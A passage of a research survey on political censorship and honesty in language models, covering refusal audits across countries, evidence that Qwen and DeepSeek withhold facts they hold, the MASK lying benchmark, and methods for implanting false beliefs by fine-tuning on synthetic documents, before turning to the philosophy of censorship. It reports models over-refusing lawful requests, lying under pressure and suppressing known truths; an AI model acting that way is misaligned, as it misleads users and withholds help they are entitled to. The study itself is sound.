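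Other requests about the same authorities showed no such gap. When asked for a yes-or-no opinion, such as whether to support the Japanese government, the models refused 41% of the time for both the restrictive places and the freer ones. When asked to justify violence or write a violent satire, they refused 92% of the time for the restrictive places and 94% for the freer ones. If the models were generally more cautious about China or Saudi Arabia, they would probably have refused more of the opinion questions too.

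The models behind these averages differed widely. Grok 4 Fast refused none of the flyers or limericks. Llama 4 Maverick refused none for the freer places but 30% for the restrictive ones, while Claude Sonnet 4 refused 16% for the freer places and 59% for the restrictive ones. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to write a flyer against Turkey's president with the explanation "This applies to any political figure, regardless of country", but it wrote flyers against Donald Trump and King Charles on all five attempts.

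Gemini 3 Pro refused to criticise the king of Thailand and cited the country's lèse-majesté laws, which make it a crime to insult the monarch but do not apply in Australia. The Oversight Board warns of "censorship-by-proxy", in which a model extends a government's restrictions to people outside that government's reach. For example, a model may refuse to help someone in Brisbane make a flyer for a protest about Saudi Arabia, even though that person is breaking no Australian law.

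The Board uses the term whether or not anyone intended the result, so its usage is broader than Messina's definition, which requires an attempt at suppression. The person in Brisbane doesn't get the flyer, whether or not anyone meant to suppress it.

Taiwan does not fit the Board's explanation well. Speech there is free, yet Taiwan had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places. Claude Opus 4 refused 82.5% of the requests about Taiwan, compared with 47.5% for the other freer places. Taiwanese law is very unlikely to be the reason. Perhaps models treat criticism of Taiwan's government as part of its dispute with China because so much writing about Taiwan concerns that dispute.

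Countries differ in many ways besides their laws, so a comparison of ten of them can't isolate the cause. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, got closer by writing requests that were identical except for the names of two cities and a government. Each asked for help with lawful, peaceful activity in China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. Half involved organising other people, for example through a petition, and the rest were research or writing tasks for one person. Half supported the government's policy and half opposed it. The table shows how often models refused the requests in English.

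| Developer's country | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| China (four models) | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| United States (four models) | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Kimi, a Chinese model, gave a practical plan for a petition in Canadian cities but directed the user to official channels when the cities were Chinese. A model that was cautious about all politics would have treated the two requests alike. This difference is the best evidence in the six audits that Chinese models treat China as a special case.

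Whether a request involved organising people affected refusals more than whether it opposed the government. Averaged over the three settings, the Chinese models refused 54% of requests to organise people in support of the government and 42% of requests to criticise it without organising anyone. Earlier research on Chinese social media, cited by Liu and colleagues, found that human censors also removed posts that might bring people together more readily than posts that criticised officials. A general tendency to refuse organising requests explains only part of this. For community events with no political content, moving from a solo task to an organised one raised refusals by 8 percentage points, compared with 27 for political requests.

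The American models also refused more often about China than about anywhere else, though much less often than Alibaba's. Their developers are not subject to China's rules in the way that Alibaba is, so some of the gap between China and other places can arise without those rules.

Liu and colleagues had less success with a simpler comparison. They compared 58 harmful political requests with 58 non-political ones of similar severity, and found that the gap between Chinese and American models was 18 points larger for the political requests. But randomly assigning the labels "Chinese" and "American" to the eight models would produce a difference at least that large about a quarter of the time. The difference disappeared when they left out GPT-4o and Gemini. Country totals depend heavily on which models a researcher chooses, while the paired requests compare each model with itself.

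### What a count of refusals leaves out

When Liu and colleagues repeated the paired requests in Chinese, the Chinese models' refusal gap between requests about China and requests about a foreign democracy fell from 62 points to about 20. However, 23% of the replies to political requests in Chinese avoided the task without refusing it, compared with 2% in English. The gap still falls if these deflections are counted as failures to help, but an auditor who counted only refusals would have overestimated how much help Chinese speakers received.

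Baidu's model Wenxiaoyan poses a similar problem. Noels and colleagues found that it rarely refused questions about Chinese figures but often left things out. To detect omissions, they looked for praise or accusations, such as a charge of war crimes, that appeared in at least 80% of the models' answers about a person, and checked which models failed to mention them. This is a clever way around the lack of an agreed list of what a biography should contain, but it is fragile. Only 9 of the 57 Chinese-born figures had any point about crimes on which enough models agreed. Most of the models were Western, so their consensus may reflect Western priorities. Wenxiaoyan also tends to write short answers about everyone, which may explain some of its omissions.

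The other audits handle evasive replies differently. The Oversight Board counted a flyer as a refusal if it praised its target or stayed neutral. Dai and colleagues described cases in which a model silently substituted or shortened a text, but they left these cases out of their refusal rates. Percentages from different audits therefore can't be compared directly.

Even a direct answer can be hard to interpret. DeepSeek-V3 gave 60 clear yes-or-no opinions on the Chinese authorities, all favourable, so a count of refusals would make it look like one of the more open models. Across the ten models, answers were also more likely to advise against protesting in restrictive countries than in freer ones. For the restrictive countries, 57% of the explanations for those answers mentioned risk, compared with 12% for the freer countries, and many read more like warnings to the user than endorsements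 of the government.

In *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models using 1,118 sensitive statements and questions in 13 languages, and collected more than 700,000 replies. For models that run online, they routed the requests through 12 countries. They counted evasion, heavy disclaimers, missing details and falsehoods as "soft moderation", which appeared in 14.3% of replies in German and 24.9% in Zulu. They suggest the rate is higher in Zulu because models have seen little Zulu text and so respond cautiously, but they did not test this.

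The researchers' category of soft moderation is too broad to measure suppression. It includes a reply in which Qwen 3, asked about the persecution of Uyghurs, hid it by saying that the Chinese government "has always pursued a policy of religious freedom". It also includes a reply in which Gemini openly disagreed with a user's statement that gay people are a burden on society and explained why. The totals also depend on the detector. The researchers' own classifier flagged 54% of replies as softly moderated, while the two general-purpose models they used for the same job flagged about 16%.

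Requests from Russia had the highest moderation rate of any location, at 33.0% compared with an average of 29.8%, but this may reflect which models were available there. OpenAI's and Google's models were unavailable in Russia, so its online results came only from DeepSeek, Grok and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Claude had the highest moderation rate of all the models tested and GPT-4.1 the lowest, so including Claude without GPT-4.1 could raise Russia's average even if no model treated Russian users differently.

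Comparing a single model's replies across countries avoids this problem. On the same set of statements about German politics, Gemini 2.5 Flash moderated more than 50% of its replies to requests from India, about 35% from Germany and about 29% from Brazil. Location seems to matter here, although the researchers did not repeat each query to see how much the replies vary by chance.

### Explaining the gaps

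Lack of knowledge is the easiest explanation to rule out, at least in some audits. DeepSeek refused to repeat text that was already in its prompt, and Kimi plainly had the information needed to organise a petition. But lack of knowledge remains a serious possibility for the wrong answers that Pan and Xu recorded and for some of the refusals that Noels and colleagues counted.

Training text probably explains many of the slanted answers. *TildeOpen LLM*, a 2026 paper on a multilingual model, argues that Russian web pages tend to repeat the state's position on subjects such as LGBT rights because Russian law suppresses the other side. The model's developers filtered their Russian-language data for this reason. State media can also make up a large share of the text available in a smaller language. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which introduces a dataset of 118 million state media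 articles, puts that share as high as 17.8% of web data for Uyghur. A model trained on text like this could produce Qwen's answer about the Uyghurs even if nobody at Alibaba had asked for it.

Refusals are harder to explain by training text, because they mostly come from post-training, but the two stages can work together. Suppose a developer trains a model to be careful with sensitive politics, without naming any country. The model may still have learned from its training text that China, Taiwan and the Thai monarchy are sensitive, and so refuse questions about them more often. This would explain why the American models refuse more often on China even if they were given no rule about it. The Oversight Board thinks something similar may be happening, with the weaker differences coming from training text and the more consistent ones from later training.

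Language seems to have less effect than the developer's country on how often models refuse. Pan and Xu found this directly, and the Board found its gap using English alone. Language has more effect on the form of the reply, as the deflections in Chinese show.

Legal caution could mean concern for the company or for the user. Most of the companies in the Board's test tell users not to break local laws, and a protest flyer can get someone arrested in Bangkok. In its flyer prompt, the Board wrote that there was a protest in the country concerned but did not say that the user was in Australia, so a model could reasonably have treated the user as being in that country. Concern for the user's safety would explain why most of the models refused flyers more often than limericks, but so would a wish to discourage protest. Adding "I live in Brisbane" to the prompt would help to distinguish between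 these explanations.

A company's caution can lead its model to refuse far more than a government wants. The Chinese models refused 42% of the requests to criticise a government without organising others, a kind of speech that Chinese censors have often tolerated. When Liu and colleagues asked the models only to classify the requests, three of the four correctly recognised 95% of these criticisms as involving no organising, so the refusals did not come from confusing the two. A developer that expects punishment for allowing too much but not for blocking too much has good reason to block broadly. Pan and Xu report that DeepSeek even refused to give travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao Zedong.

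Deliberate policy is the most likely explanation for the Chinese models' refusals about China. Rules that took effect in August 2023 require Chinese companies to keep certain political content out of their services, so the companies have a clear motive. Of the Chinese models in Pan and Xu's study, only ChatGLM dates from before the rules took effect, and it refused far less than the other three. But this is only one model, and its academic origins may have made it less likely to refuse.

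Pan and Xu caution that their study is observational and does not establish that regulation caused the refusals. Liu and colleagues make the same point about theirs, because developers in different countries also differ in their training text, methods and staff. Better evidence would come from comparing two versions of one model, released shortly before and after a new rule, or from the instructions a company gives its raters.

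## Whether the model knows what it does not say

The comparisons across countries do not settle whether a model that refuses a question, or gets it wrong, had the right answer available. If it did, the developer can't defend the result as an improvement in accuracy. The argument has four steps:

1. The model holds the true answer to some question.
2. Training makes the model withhold that answer or deny it.
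3. Training improves accuracy on a question only if it replaces a false or unsupported answer with a better one, or with an admission of ignorance.
4. So this training did not improve the model's accuracy on that question.

The conclusion applies only to that question, because the same round of training may have corrected many myths about other subjects, such as how objects fall. A model must also do more than produce the answer once to count as holding it. A model that guesses at a date will sometimes be right, and training it to stop guessing does remove errors. Most of the difficulty is therefore in the first step, establishing that the model holds the answer.

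### What "knows" can mean

People disagree about whether language models believe anything, so researchers use working definitions. The most common one is based on what the model says in other settings. By this definition, a model knows about Liu Xiaobo's trial if it describes the trial when a user asks about the history of Chinese dissidents, even if it says it has no information when a user asks about him by name. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, count a model's answer to a factual question as its belief if nothing in the prompt pushes it to lie and its answers to related questions agree.

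Another kind of evidence is the reasoning that many recent models write out before they answer. If a fact appears in the reasoning but not in the answer, the model had it available. But a model can write a sentence in its reasoning and then reject it. Some models can also control what they write in their reasoning. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable at this of the models the company has tested.

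Researchers can also record a model's internal activity while it reads statements known to be true or false, and use those recordings to train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the two apart. If the probe also works on new statements, they can apply it to the disputed ones. But the probe may be detecting something that usually accompanies truth, such as how ordinary a sentence sounds.

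### DeepSeek's reasoning and its answers

DeepSeek-R1 shows its reasoning, so researchers can compare that reasoning with its answers. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* did this in early 2025 by asking the model to comment, in Chinese, on 646 topics on which Chinese authorities had suppressed at least one article. Twelve topics (1.9%) produced an error or a blank reply. For another 72 (11%), the reasoning mentioned the topic's keywords but the answer contained none of them. These cases mostly concerned criticism of the government or its leaders and calls for collective action. None of the 20 comparison topics, which included the 2023 Maui wildfires and "Florida Man", produced either result.

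The comparison group had only 20 topics. If R1 dropped the keywords for 11% of all topics, sensitive or not, a set of 20 would still show no cases about one time in ten. The researchers also used a finer measure, the share of keywords that carried over from reasoning to answer. This is more convincing because the share was lower for the sensitive topics by more than chance would usually produce.

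The larger problem is that the keywords came from the prompt, so finding them in the reasoning shows that R1 had processed the question, but not that it had any information the answer left out. The researchers partly addressed this problem by estimating what answer the reasoning should have led to and listing the words missing from the actual answer. For topics about particular events, the missing words included "transparency" and "fact", which might point to suppression. They also included "dimension" and "core", which a censor is unlikely to object to, so part of the difference is probably style.

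The published account of R1 doesn't specify whether a filter or some other step comes between the reasoning and the answer, so the omissions may not come from the model itself.

### Ninety questions on censored subjects

In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) checked models' answers for facts instead of keywords. They wrote 90 questions on 12 subjects censored in China, including the Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs, and listed more than 1,500 facts that good answers could contain. Then they collected ten answers to each question from each of two Qwen3 models, made by Alibaba. The models often stated falsehoods but sometimes answered the same question correctly.

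An occasional correct answer doesn't prove that training suppressed the rest. Qwen's training text probably contained both Beijing's account of events and its critics' account, and a model that had learned both might give either one, usually the more common. Two other results make suppression the better explanation:

- Under ordinary questioning, the smaller model's ten answers together yielded 26% of the facts. Under other conditions the figure was 73%, although nothing in those conditions supplied information about the sensitive subjects. The facts must already have been in the model.
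- Both models could sort their own answers into truthful and untruthful almost as well as GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model that answers these questions accurately. A model that had simply absorbed Beijing's account as true should have approved its own false answers.

This weakens the idea that Qwen repeats the government's position only because its training text did. It doesn't show who wanted the falsehoods or why. The first step of the argument holds for many of these facts, so Qwen's denials of them were not corrections, whatever Alibaba intended.

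The percentages don't show how often Qwen gives false answers in everyday use, because Casademunt and colleagues started with 960 questions and kept those on which the larger model was least accurate. They preferred questions that drew a mix of true and false answers to ones the model always refused. GPT-4.1 mini also supplied the facts, and although a Google model checked them, a gap or error they shared would distort Qwen's score. Three much larger Chinese models, including DeepSeek-R1, scored below 30 out of 100 for accuracy and completeness on the same questions, so small size doesn't explain the pattern.

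Asking a chatbot whether it has just misled someone is not a reliable way to find out. When asked whether its last answer had been inaccurate or biased, the smaller Qwen model said yes more often after truthful answers than after untruthful ones.

### Falsehoods that pass inside a task

A model can also repeat a claim it knows is false even when nobody wanted to suppress the truth. Chen and colleagues tested 300 false statements, including one embedded in a request to summarise Einstein's Nobel Prize speech "for his theory of relativity". Einstein won the prize for his work on the photoelectric effect. A model that would point this out if asked directly may write the summary without comment.

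Chen and colleagues measured how often this happened among the statements that each model had corrected in isolation. The rate ranged from 19% for Qwen3.5-Plus to 90% for GPT-5.1, and exceeded 80% for four of the eight models. The researchers wrote up to ten versions of the task for each statement, and a model typically left the falsehood uncorrected within the first four. The rates may therefore overstate how often this would happen with a single ordinary request.

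Chen and colleagues tested whether the model still registered the error, using 134 statements that a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, had corrected alone but accepted inside a task. They measured how unexpected the false words were to the model in each setting, and the two measurements had a correlation of 0.96 across the statements. They conclude that the model detected the error both times and that the task affected only what it did next. That may be right, but rare names and odd phrasing would also make words unexpected in both settings. The model corrected all 134 statements when they stood alone, which is plainer evidence that it could recognize the errors.

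This failure isn't censorship under Messina's definition, because nobody is trying to suppress the correction. The statements cover 21 fields, including sport, mathematics and architecture, and no party or company has an interest in hiding who won which prize for what. Whether the model corrects the claim depends on the form of the request, and a user who asks about the claim directly will usually get the truth. The definition's clause about material interests doesn't apply either, even if developers train models to follow instructions because customers pay for it. That clause covers suppressing content because it would hurt the suppressor, and a model that keeps strictly to its task will leave out any correction, whatever it is about.

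Qwen3.5-Plus was the best of the eight models at correcting general falsehoods inside a task, but Qwen3.5-397B, from the same family, was one of the three large models that scored below 30 on the censored subjects. These are separate problems, so testing for only one would give a misleading picture of the other.

### Honesty under pressure

MASK, a benchmark by Ren and colleagues, tests whether a model under pressure will contradict the answers it gives to neutral questions. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a checkable fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The testers first give the model a reason to misstate the fact, for instance by asking it to draft a press statement for someone the truth would embarrass. Separately, they ask about the fact neutrally three times, and for yes-or-no facts they add two related questions. If the neutral answers agree, the testers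 treat them as the model's belief. The model has lied if its statement under pressure contradicts that belief, and it is inaccurate if the belief is false.

Ren and colleagues scored accuracy and honesty separately. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest about what they knew (−0.60). In early 2025, lying rates for the ten models they list ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2.

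The top honesty scores on the official leaderboard, Scale Labs' *MASK*, had since risen to about 96% by October 2026, while many models from 2025 were still near 50%. The score is the share of examples in which the model did not lie, so evasive replies and cases with no stable belief count towards it. About 25% to 35% of replies fall into those groups.

Progress has not been steady. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is less honest on MASK than its other recent models. When the system prompt steers it that way, it is more willing to write that the Moon landing was faked or that aliens built the pyramids. In its reasoning, the model recognises that the claim is false, then treats the request as "low-harm". This is one of the clearest examples of a model knowing the truth but not stating it.

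Whether such replies are lies depends partly on whether the reader understands them as a performance. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* reports a dishonesty rate of 1.9% on a version of MASK that no longer counts obvious role-play as lying. The LessWrong post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* reports that another xAI model, Grok Code Fast 1, had a rate of 71.9% in 2025, above the company's limit of 50%. The change in grading is reasonable in principle, because an actor who says false lines isn't lying, but it means the two figures can't be used to measure how much the models improved.

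MASK would be a poor detector of censorship. Like the standard proposed in *Truthful AI*, it doesn't penalise silence. It would also misjudge the Qwen models. MASK uses neutral questions to establish what a model believes, but on censored subjects those questions trigger the false answer. If that answer were consistent, MASK would record it as the model's belief and class the model as honest but mistaken.

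### Withholding for a good reason

A model should still withhold some correct information, such as a working bomb recipe or a private person's phone number.

Two Anthropic products clearly show that a model can withhold information without any change in what it knows. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, with identical internal numbers. Fable, the version for the general public, has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Vetted users of Mythos get looser safeguards. Anthropic justifies the difference by the risk of misuse and doesn't suggest that Fable is better informed about biology. It also admits that the safeguards block some harmless requests.

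A developer that makes its model withhold a known fact has to defend the decision on grounds such as privacy or safety rather than accuracy. Denying the fact is harder to defend than declining to give it. A model can truthfully refuse by saying "I don't share private phone numbers." The claim "I have no information about that person" may be false, and a made-up number could lead strangers to contact somebody else. If a developer worries that an open refusal would reveal that the model has the number, it can have the model refuse all such requests in the same words, whether or not it has the answer.

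### When training changes the belief

The other limit is more awkward for an auditor, because training can change what a model believes as well as what it says. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to give models false beliefs. In their most successful method, another model writes tens of thousands of documents, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, set in a world where the falsehood is true. The researchers then fine-tune the target model on these documents. One of their 24 falsehoods was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is about 350°F.

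A model that merely parroted the sentence would give itself away on related tasks, so Slocum and colleagues tested how deep the belief went:

- They set tasks where the fact mattered indirectly, such as writing software for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. The model generally used the false temperature.
- They told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense, and in another test had a second model argue against it for four rounds. Most of the beliefs survived, and the model often argued back.
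- They applied probes trained on ordinary true and false statements. For most subjects the probes classed the new falsehood as true and the original fact as false.

The method worked badly for falsehoods that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law (it follows an inverse square law) used the wrong law in physics problems, but could identify it as an error when asked to criticise a text. The hammer myth would probably be just as fragile, since it conflicts with so much else a model has learned. Invented events were much easier to implant. A stricter probe, trained to separate implanted falsehoods from truths, missed all the falsehoods about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

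Political history consists largely of claims about events, so a government might find it easier to make a model deny a massacre than deny gravity. But the facts that Slocum and colleagues implanted were isolated, whereas the trial of Liu Xiaobo is tied to his Nobel Prize, his writings and thousands of news reports. To make a model deny the trial, a developer would have to change or contradict much of that material.

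Later research disagrees about how thoroughly the method works. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) used about 4,600 documents for each belief and found no clear case of a model doubting an implanted belief. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, had less success when they tried to overturn an association that a model already had. They used documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a task to score well without doing it properly) as acceptable. The models came to describe reward hacking favourably, but when later training taught them to do it, they still began to misbehave more broadly, as models without the documents do. They had apparently kept the old association between cheating and bad character despite their new opinion.

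If retraining does succeed, the model is like Marta, the official who sincerely believed the false history she enforced. It would give the same false answer in every setting, its reasoning would contain no trace of the truth, and a probe might class the falsehood as true. Finding hidden knowledge is therefore good evidence that a denial isn't a correction, but failing to find any is only weak evidence that it is one. The first step of the argument doesn't apply to such a model, because the model no longer holds the true answer. Its developer still can't claim to have made it more accurate, since the training replaced a true belief with a false one. As in Marta's case, only outside evidence would show this.

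## How sure a developer must be before refusing a claim

Anyone can look up whether Liu Xiaobo went to prison, or watch David Scott drop the hammer and the feather on the Moon. Other claims haven't yet been shown to be true or false, but a developer still has to decide how its assistant should treat them. Good reason to think such a claim is false may not be good reason to keep it from users. In 2021 Facebook had to reverse a decision that had assumed it was.

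### Facebook and the origin of COVID-19

On 8 February 2021 Facebook added more claims, including that COVID-19 is "man-made or manufactured", to the list of false claims about the pandemic that it would remove from Facebook and Instagram. Rosen (2020), the company's head of integrity, described the added claims as "debunked" in *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation*, a notice that Facebook kept updating. Rosen said the company had consulted the World Health Organization and other health bodies. Facebook could remove accounts that kept sharing the claims.

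The ban on this claim lasted 107 days. On 26 May Facebook announced that it would no longer remove the claim, "in light of ongoing investigations" and after consulting public health experts. Morris (2021), in *Facebook will no longer remove claims that COVID-19 is man-made*, reported that questions about the virus's origin had grown more prominent over the previous week. Reuters (2021), in *Facebook no longer banning posts calling coronavirus 'man-made'*, reported that the change came as President Biden announced an inquiry into the origin.

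Facebook had stopped treating the virus's origin as settled, but it didn't say that the virus was man-made, or even that new evidence pointed that way. The rule therefore passed the revision test, but for three and a half months Facebook had been removing claims on one side of a question that it later accepted was still under investigation.

Facebook's stated reason for the removals in February 2021 was mainly that the claim was false, so whether they were justified depended largely on how sure the company was entitled to be. Danger to users doesn't explain them well. In April 2020 Rosen had justified removing some posts, such as claims that drinking bleach cures the virus, because they could lead to imminent physical harm. A theory about where the virus came from doesn't create that kind of danger.

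### Why knowledge may not be enough

Joshi argues in *The Censor’s Burden* (2024) that Facebook's sort of confidence is rarely sufficient. Suppose a censor wants to protect a claim, P, by suppressing the case against it. For Facebook, P was "the virus is not man-made". The argument has five steps:

1. Evidence about most claims arrives over time, and a rational person revises their beliefs as it arrives.
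2. It takes less support to justify believing P than to justify blocking future evidence against P.
3. Even knowing P doesn't justify blocking future evidence against it.
4. Suppressing the case against P blocks such evidence, or discourages people from finding and sharing it.
5. So justified censorship requires more than knowledge of P.

For the second step, Joshi describes a researcher whose large study finds that one thing causes another. The researcher may reasonably believe the result, but would be wrong to ignore later studies, which might fail to reproduce it or might find another cause.

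A reasonable belief can collapse quickly. Being 95% sure of P means putting the odds that it is true at 19 to 1. If a new finding is ten times as likely when P is false as when it is true, the odds drop to 19 to 10, and confidence falls to about 66%. A second, independent finding of the same strength lowers it to 16%. Someone whose confidence rests on hundreds of studies has less reason to expect such findings than someone relying on one study, though both are 95% sure.

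The third step is more controversial because of an old puzzle. If someone knows P, any evidence against P is misleading, so it seems they could safely ignore it. In reply, Joshi gives the example of someone who knows that friends are meeting at a certain restaurant. That knowledge justifies driving there but not refusing to read text messages on the way. People sometimes think they know things that they don't, and they can't tell the difference from their confidence alone. Knowing that they know P doesn't help either, because evidence against P would also be evidence against their knowing it.

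Some readers will think that a driver who ought to check for messages never knew where the dinner was. Joshi concedes this and suggests they use another example. The disagreement makes little practical difference to developers. If knowledge requires near-certainty, a developer that is 95% sure doesn't have it, and if knowledge requires less, having it isn't enough to justify a block.

Joshi also makes the censor's task easier than it would be in practice by imagining an unbiased censor and an audience with many biases. A company worried about lawsuits and advertisers starts in a worse position than that censor. Joshi borrows Messina's definition of censorship, which doesn't list falsity among its grounds. But the burden comes from blocking evidence, so a developer that blocks a claim purely because it thinks the claim is false would bear it too.

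A censor who meets the standard at first may later stop meeting it. The philosopher David Lewis imagined an inquisitor who debates heretics with an open mind, remains unconvinced and then burns them. Joshi answers that the inquisitor's justification weakens over time. If censors had banned all criticism of Newton's physics in 1859, physicists would have had little reason to look for its flaws and no way to publish them, and Einstein's theory might never have appeared. People living under the ban would have had less reason to trust Newton than their grandparents had, because they couldn't know what the ban had hidden. This part of the argument assumes that the censorship works, so a chatbot's refusal would do much less damage if physicists could ignore it.

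### Barring one argument or a whole claim

Some people argued that COVID-19 must be man-made because the "19" was a version number, but it stands for 2019, the year the disease appeared. Barring only this argument would be what Joshi calls narrow censorship. Facebook's rule was wide because it covered the claim that COVID-19 was man-made, and so every argument for it.

A narrow censor needs good grounds for thinking that the argument fails, that many people would fall for it, and that nobody would learn anything else from it. A reader may learn something else if the evidence supports a different conclusion from the speaker's. Someone censoring the version-number argument probably meets all three conditions. A wide censor needs much more, namely good grounds for thinking that no evidence anyone might uncover would matter much. Joshi thinks this is almost never true of live scientific or public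 controversies.

Weak evidence still matters. Someone who sees a coin land heads nine times in ten tosses can reasonably conclude that it is biased. If the eleventh toss is tails, that conclusion is still reasonable, but they should be a little less confident in it. If someone hid that toss from them, they would be slightly too confident.

Both kinds of censorship assume that the audience is gullible. If readers could see for themselves that an argument was bad, there would be no need to hide it. Joshi cites psychologists who think that people are fairly vigilant, because rivals would have exploited anyone who believed everything. They also point out that mass persuasion based on falsehoods often fails. But this evidence is about people in general, so it doesn't rule out that a particular technical argument would fool most non-specialists. Joshi accepts that experts can sometimes see through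 evidence that novices can't.

For those cases, Joshi proposes warning people in advance. If an expert tells people that they will come across a certain argument and that it is misleading, they can reasonably discount it even without following the details. Chatbots are well suited to this because they can add the warning when somebody asks. But repeated claims tend to seem true even when they are false, so an expert's warning may not be enough to counter them. Joshi replies that censorship can have the same effect, because people then repeatedly hear the permitted half of the evidence.

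### Silencing an opinion without calling it false

Joshi's argument builds on one in John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). In an essay on the website The Victorian Web, the philosopher C. L. Ten separates two of Mill's arguments about human fallibility. One is that people make mistakes, so suppressing opinions will sometimes suppress the truth. Mill's example is the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius, who was wiser than most people and still made mistakes. A critic can reply that everybody, including censors, has to act on fallible judgement.

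Mill's other argument answers this critic. He thinks that without open discussion, fallible people have no good grounds for believing the opinion is false. "All silencing of discussion is an assumption of infallibility," he wrote. Joshi's version is easier to accept because Joshi grants that the censor may be justified in believing P and denies only that this justifies the block.

The English lawyer James Fitzjames Stephen attacked Mill in *Liberty, Equality, Fraternity* (1873). In a passage that Joshi quotes, Stephen points out that someone can silence an opinion without saying that it is false. They may even suppress it "because it is true", or because its truth is doubtful and they think discussion undesirable. Such a censor does not assume they are infallible about the opinion.

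Stephen is right that someone can suppress a claim without assuming it is false, as a working bomb recipe shows. Mill answers that an opinion's usefulness is itself a matter of opinion, so the censor still claims certainty, but about usefulness instead of truth. Ten finds this answer incomplete. A government might suppress statements that some race is stupid because they would set off riots in a tense city, yet leave people free to dispute whether riots would follow. Mill also held that nobody can judge an opinion's usefulness without knowing whether it is true. Ten thinks this goes too far, since the riots might happen whether or not the statements were true.

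A developer that refuses to repeat a claim because of the harm it could do needs to be sure of that harm, but not that the claim is false. If it withheld the theory that COVID-19 was man-made for fear of attacks on people of Chinese descent, it would have to show that the danger was real and let users question that. If it also told users that the theory had been debunked, it would have to show that too.

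Predictions of harm also go out of date. A rumour that is dangerous during a panic may be harmless a year later, so somebody has to keep checking whether it is still dangerous. Joshi adds that censors share responsibility for what others do in ignorance, as a person who hides evidence of a murder shares the blame when a court convicts the wrong suspect. If nobody could discuss whether a laboratory had made a virus, governments might neglect the rules for such experiments, and the censor would be partly responsible for the result.

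### Protecting people from misleading evidence

A developer might instead withhold evidence to keep its users from forming false beliefs. Philosophers call this epistemic paternalism. Jackson, in *What’s Epistemic about Epistemic Paternalism?*, provisionally defines it as deliberately and significantly interfering with someone's inquiry, without their consent, to improve their beliefs or knowledge.

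The usual example, from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, is a judge who keeps evidence from a jury. Jurors who hear about a defendant's old convictions may give them too much weight, so they may reach a more accurate verdict if they don't hear about them. According to Dufraimont's *Evidence Law and the Jury*, the orthodox explanation for such rules is that jurors have no training in weighing evidence. Many people who ask a chatbot about medicine arguably have no such training either. A patient who reads that a vitamin cured cancer in a study of twelve people may not know that several large trials found no effect.

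A developer faces fewer checks than a judge, which weakens the analogy with a court. Lawyers for both sides usually know what the judge has excluded and can argue about it, a higher court can review the decision, and the ruling covers only one trial. A developer can exclude evidence for millions of users without hearing from anyone who disagrees. Jackson also doubts that the judge's motive is mainly about beliefs, since judges want to convict the guilty and free the innocent. Developers have mixed motives too. One that withholds the vitamin study may care about both its users' beliefs and the risk of being sued.

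Joshi (2025) argues in *Science Communication, Paternalism, and Spillovers* that hiding evidence can also distort people's thinking about other subjects, because they fit new evidence into everything else they know. Suppose the vitamin study was useless as evidence about cancer but also recorded that high doses interfered with a common heart drug. A user who takes that drug would miss a warning they needed, and the developer could hardly have foreseen this without knowing the user's medical history.

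Jackson's point that interference comes in degrees suggests a better way to help the patient. Any answer has to put something first, and the order in which people receive evidence influences them, so an assistant can start with the large trials and then describe the small study and its faults. This protects the patient about as well as hiding the study would, and the patient can still look it up.

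### A thousand judgements at 95%

Suppose a developer reviews 1,000 disputed claims and, for each one, is 95% sure it is false. If the developer is well calibrated, about 950 of the claims are false and about 50 are true. An assistant that refuses to state or discuss any of them will therefore suppress about 50 true claims along with the false ones, and the developer cannot tell which 50 because it was equally sure about all 1,000.

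The number could vary, but it will usually fall between 36 and 64 if the errors are independent of one another. If hundreds of the judgements rely on the same health agency, one mistake by the agency could make many of them wrong. The errors may also be unevenly spread across subjects. If the developer is right about 99% of 500 medical claims and 91% of 500 political ones, it still averages 95%, but it would suppress 5 medical truths and 45 political ones.

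Some people will think it acceptable to lose 50 true claims to stop 950 false ones. A simple count of harms supports them unless losing a true claim is more than 19 times as bad as letting a false one through. Raising the required certainty to 99% would cut the expected loss to 10 true claims per 1,000 blocked and raise the break-even ratio from 19 to 99, although fewer claims would qualify for blocking.

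The simple count leaves out how many mistakes are later discovered. Suppose that, with open discussion, new evidence exposes a fifth of the developer's remaining mistakes each year. After five years, about 16 of the 50 are left. If suppression halves that rate, because fewer people hear of the claims or study them, about 30 are left. These rates are invented, and the second would be much closer to the first if people relied mainly on other sources. But the comparison shows why Joshi cares more about how a policy affects future evidence than about how accurate it is at the start.

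Now suppose the assistant suppresses none of the claims. It states each one, says it is 95% confident that the claim is false, and sets out the evidence on both sides. It will describe about 50 true claims as probably false, but the 95% figure will still be accurate for the whole set. A reader who knows something the developer doesn't, such as an epidemiologist who has just seen unpublished data, could recognise that one of the 50 is true and disagree with the assistant.

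Reporting claims can also mislead people. If 100 people read about each claim and two of them believe it regardless, the assistant will have helped to create about 1,900 false beliefs and only 100 true ones. That ratio assumes readers can't tell true claims from false ones any better than the developer can. The case for reporting depends on some readers being able to, or on later evidence reaching people who would otherwise never have heard of the claim. If neither is likely and the false beliefs could kill people, the developer has a reason to withhold the claims, but that reason is the potential harm.

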